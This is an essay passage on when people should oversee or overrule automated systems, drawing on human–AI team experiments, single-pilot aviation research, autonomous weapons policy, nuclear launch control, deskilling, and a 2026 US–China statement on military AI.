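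Demanding a large margin makes more sense if the company tested its machine under supervision. The test record then includes errors that the supervisor caught, and supervisors are probably more alert during a six-week trial than they will be three years later. The safety driver in Uber's fatal crash in Tempe was looking at her phone even during testing.

### When people and AI decide together

An alert supervisor can still do harm by overruling a machine that was right. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments that measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and gave 370 separate results.

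The study used Hedges' g to compare results from different tasks. Hedges' g is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. A positive number means the combination did better.

| Comparison | Effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
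| The same, in tasks that involve choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in tasks that involve creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were better than AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People usually did better with an AI's help than alone, but when the AI was better than they were, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone. In one group of experiments, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time on their own, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. When the task was classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI also 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

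The last row of the table matters most for a machine that has outperformed human operators. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Many hospitals and regulators imagine human oversight working this way. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference on average.

The experiments are a limited guide to safety-critical work. Some participants were doctors, but others were students or people doing small online jobs, and the AI systems are now several years old. The averages also don't distinguish a trivial mistake from a fatal one. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task, as Zerilli and his co-authors recommend. The average result of those three was positive, at +0.22, but far too uncertain to show a benefit.

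The participants also had little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same experiments in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. A typical experiment lasted one session, with about 30 decisions, no practice and no feedback on whether participants had been right. Where participants received both this feedback and the AI's explanations, the human and AI together did somewhat better than the better of the two alone (+0.30). With explanations but no feedback, they did worse (−0.31).

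This is a reason to be more hopeful about supervision, though not yet a strong one. The interval for the first figure includes zero, and none of the experiments tested the effect of feedback by giving it to some participants and withholding it from others. Feedback is also hard to provide in some of the jobs where it matters most. A radiologist who overrules a machine and clears a scan may not learn about the missed cancer for years. *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2025) reports disappointing results when the researcher Alex Moehring gave AI to fact-checkers and radiologists.

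### Who should win a disagreement?

If people worsen results by overruling a machine that performs better than they do, perhaps they should lose the power to overrule it. Millar and Kerr defend roughly this conclusion in *Delegation, relinquishment, and responsibility*. They call a machine an expert if strong evidence shows that it does a well-defined task better, on average, than the average human expert. Doctors already accept that they should choose the treatment the best evidence favours, so they should also hand a decision to the machine if the evidence shows that it decides better. Millar and Kerr call this "the normative pull of evidence".

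They test the argument on urgent cases in which the machine and a human expert disagree and nobody has time to find out why. Either may be right, but whoever has to choose can't tell which, and the only general guide is the machine's better record. A doctor who overrules the machine and saves the patient was therefore lucky, and the good outcome doesn't justify the decision.

The argument is right about averages but too quick to apply them to disagreements. Suppose a diagnosis is a yes-or-no question, which the machine answers correctly with probability m and the doctor with probability d. If their errors are independent, the chance that the machine is right when they disagree is

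m(1 − d) ÷ [m(1 − d) + d(1 − m)]

Suppose a machine is right 90% of the time, a doctor is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the machine is right 69% of the time, so the hospital should side with the machine but expect the doctor to be right in almost a third of disagreements. If the doctor is right 97% of the time on another kind of case and the machine is still right 90% of the time, the machine is right in only 22% of disagreements, and the hospital should side with the doctor.

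The psychologist Paul Meehl gave a famous example of such a case in 1954. A formula may predict very accurately whether a man will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. A doctor may similarly have information that the machine lacks, such as that the patient has been taking a relative's pills. But people believe they have found such exceptions too often. The participants who judged hotel reviews presumably thought they had good reasons to overrule the AI, and on the whole they were wrong.

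Millar and Kerr accept that some machine errors are obvious, but they doubt that experts can reliably recognise them in the moment. A hospital can test this by recording every disagreement between its doctors and the machine and later checking who was right. If the doctors were right about drug interactions and wrong about X-rays, they should have the final word only on drug interactions. The hospital would still be following the evidence, but for each kind of decision instead of as one average for the whole job.

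Following the machine creates a different problem when it is wrong, because the hospital may be unable to explain why the machine chose a harmful treatment and can only point to the machine's record. Millar and Kerr see this as a paradox, since relying on evidence leaves the hospital with no evidence about the decision that went wrong. If liability has been accepted, an insurer can pay the patient without an explanation, but the family may still not learn why the harm happened.

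### One pilot awake in the cockpit

Airliners already fly themselves for most of the cruise, with two pilots watching. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot sleep while the other flies alone for two to two and a half hours at a time. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to find out whether this would be as safe as having both pilots on duty. The *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that it would be.

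If the lone pilot became ill, others might not notice soon enough. In an old simulator study, the other pilot took 90 seconds on average to notice subtle signs of incapacity. The researchers found no instrument that could detect every form of it. A flight attendant could look in every 15 minutes, but might arrive too late or not notice that the pilot was confused. The lone pilot might also fall asleep. In the project's simulator experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the period when one pilot was alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off.

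A sleeping pilot is a poor backup because people can remain groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking. If the cabin suddenly lost pressure at 35,000 feet, the pilot would have perhaps 15 seconds to wake, understand what had happened and put on a mask.

A lone pilot also has nobody to check their decisions. In one simulated emergency, the pilot chose the wrong airport to divert to, and nobody corrected the mistake until the other pilot came back. Rutten and colleagues found no technology or procedure that could fully replace this kind of checking.

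The manufacturers did not give the researchers details of the systems they were developing, so the report cannot show that those systems would fail. The simulator experiments involved few participants, and grogginess had no measurable effect on crew performance. This lack of evidence is enough to withhold approval, but it doesn't prove that the arrangement is dangerous.

EASA has since paused its work on the idea, according to AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025). Flying with only one pilot on board is even further off, and the agency called it "not foreseeable in the next decade", as AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* reports. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, goes further, arguing that automation cannot make up for the missing pilot without compromising safety. Its members' jobs depend on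 the answer, but it agrees with the researchers about the current evidence.

These findings apply only partly to pilotless aircraft. Several of the risks exist only because a human pilot remains, since a computer doesn't fall asleep, faint or need the toilet. The concerns about checking and unexpected failures would still apply to a computer. In 2010 an engine on a Qantas A380 broke apart after take-off from Singapore and damaged so many systems that the five pilots who happened to be in the cockpit spent about 50 minutes working through the alerts before landing safely. Accident statistics include the crashes that pilots cause but not most of those they prevent, so a developer who relied on these statistics would set the human baseline too low.

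### Weapons that choose their own targets

Aviation regulators would accept fewer pilots if the evidence were good enough, but many opponents of autonomous weapons would reject them whatever the evidence. Once someone activates such a weapon, it can select and attack targets without further human action.

American policy does not ban autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend ships or bases against sudden missile attacks, when a person would be too slow to choose each target.

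One objection appeals to human dignity. Christof Heyns, then a United Nations special rapporteur, argued in 2013 that machines should not have the power of life and death over people. On this view, whoever decides to kill should at least be able to grasp what a life is worth, and a machine that kills by matching sensor data to a target profile treats its victim as an object. The objection holds that such killing would be wrong even if machines killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do.

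The best reply to the dignity objection is that existing weapons can also kill without anyone considering the value of the victim's life. A landmine kills whoever steps on it, and an artillery crew may never see the people it hits. The civilians whom a more accurate machine would spare also deserve consideration, and it is hard to justify letting them die so that a human can make the decision. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines could behave better than soldiers because they don't act out of fear or revenge. The dignity objection is persuasive when the decision requires understanding a person, such as judging whether a frightened man is surrendering, but it has little force against a system that shoots down missiles.

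The other main objection is the responsibility gap. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that if an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime, neither the programmer nor the commander could fairly be blamed. Accepted liability is a poor remedy because compensation is not enough accountability for a massacre, and victims in an enemy country may be unable to claim it.

But a commander who sends an unpredictable weapon into a crowded town is to blame for that decision, whatever the weapon does next. Having a human make the decision does not guarantee accountability either. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer had recorded the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending. The United States later paid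 compensation, but nobody was prosecuted. For human crews and machines alike, accountability depends on whether a government is willing to investigate its own forces.

### What Washington and Beijing said in November 2026

President Trump and President Xi discussed the use of AI in military decisions in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

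Bessent also described the agreement in narrower terms, saying that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" and that no major operation should begin without a human involved. A drone's selection of one lorry to destroy is a military decision but hardly a major operation. On the narrower reading, a general could approve an offensive and leave every later choice of target to machines.

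According to China's account, which the columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported in December, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Control ought to mean more than involvement. An officer who has four seconds to approve a target recommended by a computer is involved in the decision, but Bainbridge would not have expected the officer to check the recommendation.

Voice of America reported in November that the agreement on military decisions did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. A useful version would specify which decisions need a person, what information that person must have and how long they have to decide. Even then, it would be hard to verify, because a software change could let a weapon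 act without waiting for approval.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

The two countries had already made a narrower commitment in November 2024, when Xi and Joe Biden, then the US president, affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to Renshaw and Hunnicutt in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*. The risk of an irreversible catastrophe is a common reason for keeping people in charge, and nuclear war is the clearest example of one.

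A government can require both an officer and the machine to agree before a launch. Leaving the choice to the officer alone would make catastrophe more likely if officers are more likely than the machine to launch by mistake, since human mistakes are just as irreversible. Suppose a warning system mistakes one harmless event in 1,000 for an attack, and an officer judging alone would make that mistake once in 100. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about only one event in 100,000. But if the officer trusts the machine and accepts 90% of its false alarms, both will be wrong about roughly one event in 1,100, which is little better than the machine alone.

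Requiring two approvals also makes a country more likely to fail to respond to a real attack. For nuclear weapons that risk is probably worth taking, since a country with missiles on submarines can still retaliate later. Emergency braking should not require a person's permission, because the car would hit the pedestrian while it waited. A human veto is therefore most valuable when a wrong action would be far worse than a delay. This is compatible with the finding that people reduce the accuracy of machines that outperform them, because a veto can lower overall accuracy and still prevent the worst kind of mistake.

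### Too few cases to learn from

Proving a machine's performance requires many cases to test it on, and some decisions almost never arise. Nobody can run 300 nuclear crises to see how often a machine makes the wrong decision. A developer could simulate them, but a simulation includes only the false alarms its designers thought of.

In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought an enemy making a real attack would launch many more. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket launches, a previously unknown edge case.

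Petrov's judgement is one case, though, and another officer might have reported an attack. The evidence for human judgement in such crises is thin. People have controlled nuclear weapons for about 80 years without an accidental nuclear attack, but by the rule of three, that record is compatible with a yearly risk of almost 4%. It is still better than no record, which is what a new machine would have. When there is no good evidence for either, it is reasonable to keep the arrangement that has worked so far, particularly if a single failure could leave no chance to correct it.

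This reason should weaken as evidence accumulates. It is a weak reason to refuse a prescribing system that has handled a million renewals, and it applies only partly to aircraft. Serious emergencies are rare on any one flight, but airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, and investigators study the near misses closely. A machine could run alongside the pilots for years without acting, while engineers compared its choices with theirs. Even years of this would fall far short of testing aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

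### Keeping skills for the day the machine fails

If a machine does all the work, the people who could take over may forget how. Budzyń and colleagues reported signs of this in 2025 at four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to look for growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found a growth that can become cancer 28.4% of the time before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall, but Bainbridge had predicted a similar effect four decades earlier.

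Society needs to preserve the old skill when the work cannot stop while the machine is repaired. A hospital cannot suspend cancer diagnosis for a month while it repairs its software, so it needs doctors who can still read scans. The skill is less necessary for machines that can stop safely, such as a lift or a robotaxi that can park itself. Few people worry that hardly anyone can now operate a manual lift.

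Loss of human skill is rarely a good reason to reject a better machine, because paying for training can preserve the skill without putting people back in charge. Suppose a machine makes five errors per 1,000 scans and doctors make ten. If doctors read a tenth of the scans unaided, the overall rate rises from 5 to 5.5 per 1,000, which is a modest increase to accept for a working backup. The hospital could avoid even that increase by having doctors practise on old scans whose results it already knows. The doctors would also find out at once whether they were right, which participants in most of the experiments on people and AI did not.

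### The person who can refuse

On the night of 9 November 1989, Harald Jäger, an officer at a Berlin Wall crossing, opened the gate to a growing crowd without permission from his superiors. A machine programmed to keep the gate closed would not have opened it. Governments need many people to carry out their orders, and the chance that some will refuse limits what governments can do.

Suppose an illegal order needs 100 soldiers, each with an independent 5% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. A hundred copies of one program would all obey or all refuse. One refusal may not stop a massacre, but it can delay the killing, encourage others to refuse or leave a witness willing to testify.

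There are two serious objections to keeping a human in charge because a person can refuse a bad order. First, people obey terrible orders far more often than they like to think. In Stanley Milgram's experiment, published in 1963, 26 of 40 participants followed instructions to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks of up to 450 volts. Second, the independence that lets a person refuse also lets them abuse their position, as the Germanwings co-pilot did when he deliberately crashed his plane.

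Engineers could also program a machine to reject illegal orders, and it would have no career or family to fear for. But whoever controls the software could remove that rule from every copy overnight, which nobody could do to the consciences of 100,000 soldiers. This is perhaps the best reason to keep people in armies and police forces even if machines make fewer mistakes, and none of the four criteria covers it. The fourth, security against tampering, concerns attackers who could turn the machine against its duty, but here the danger comes from its rightful owner. This reason hardly applies to taxi drivers, who seldom receive orders that the public needs them to refuse.

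### Did the people at risk agree?

A patient who distrusts an AI prescriber can usually see a doctor instead, and will bear most of the consequences of that choice. Pedestrians have no such choice about robotaxis. Civilians in a war have even less say over autonomous weapons, because they can't vote in the country that sends them.

Pedestrians never agreed to human drivers either, and if every person had a veto, no vehicle could use the roads. For shared risks, the nearest thing to consent is a decision by a government that the affected people can vote out, made after they have seen the evidence and had a chance to object. Utah did poorly by that standard, because its medical licensing board learned of the first prescribing pilot program only after the program had begun. A company that publishes its crash data and accepts restrictions from the cities where it operates has a better claim to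 public consent.

Respect for consent therefore supports letting patients choose a human doctor, even one slightly worse than the machine, as long as they know this. It gives less support to letting people keep driving once machines are much safer, because human drivers also put other road users at risk.
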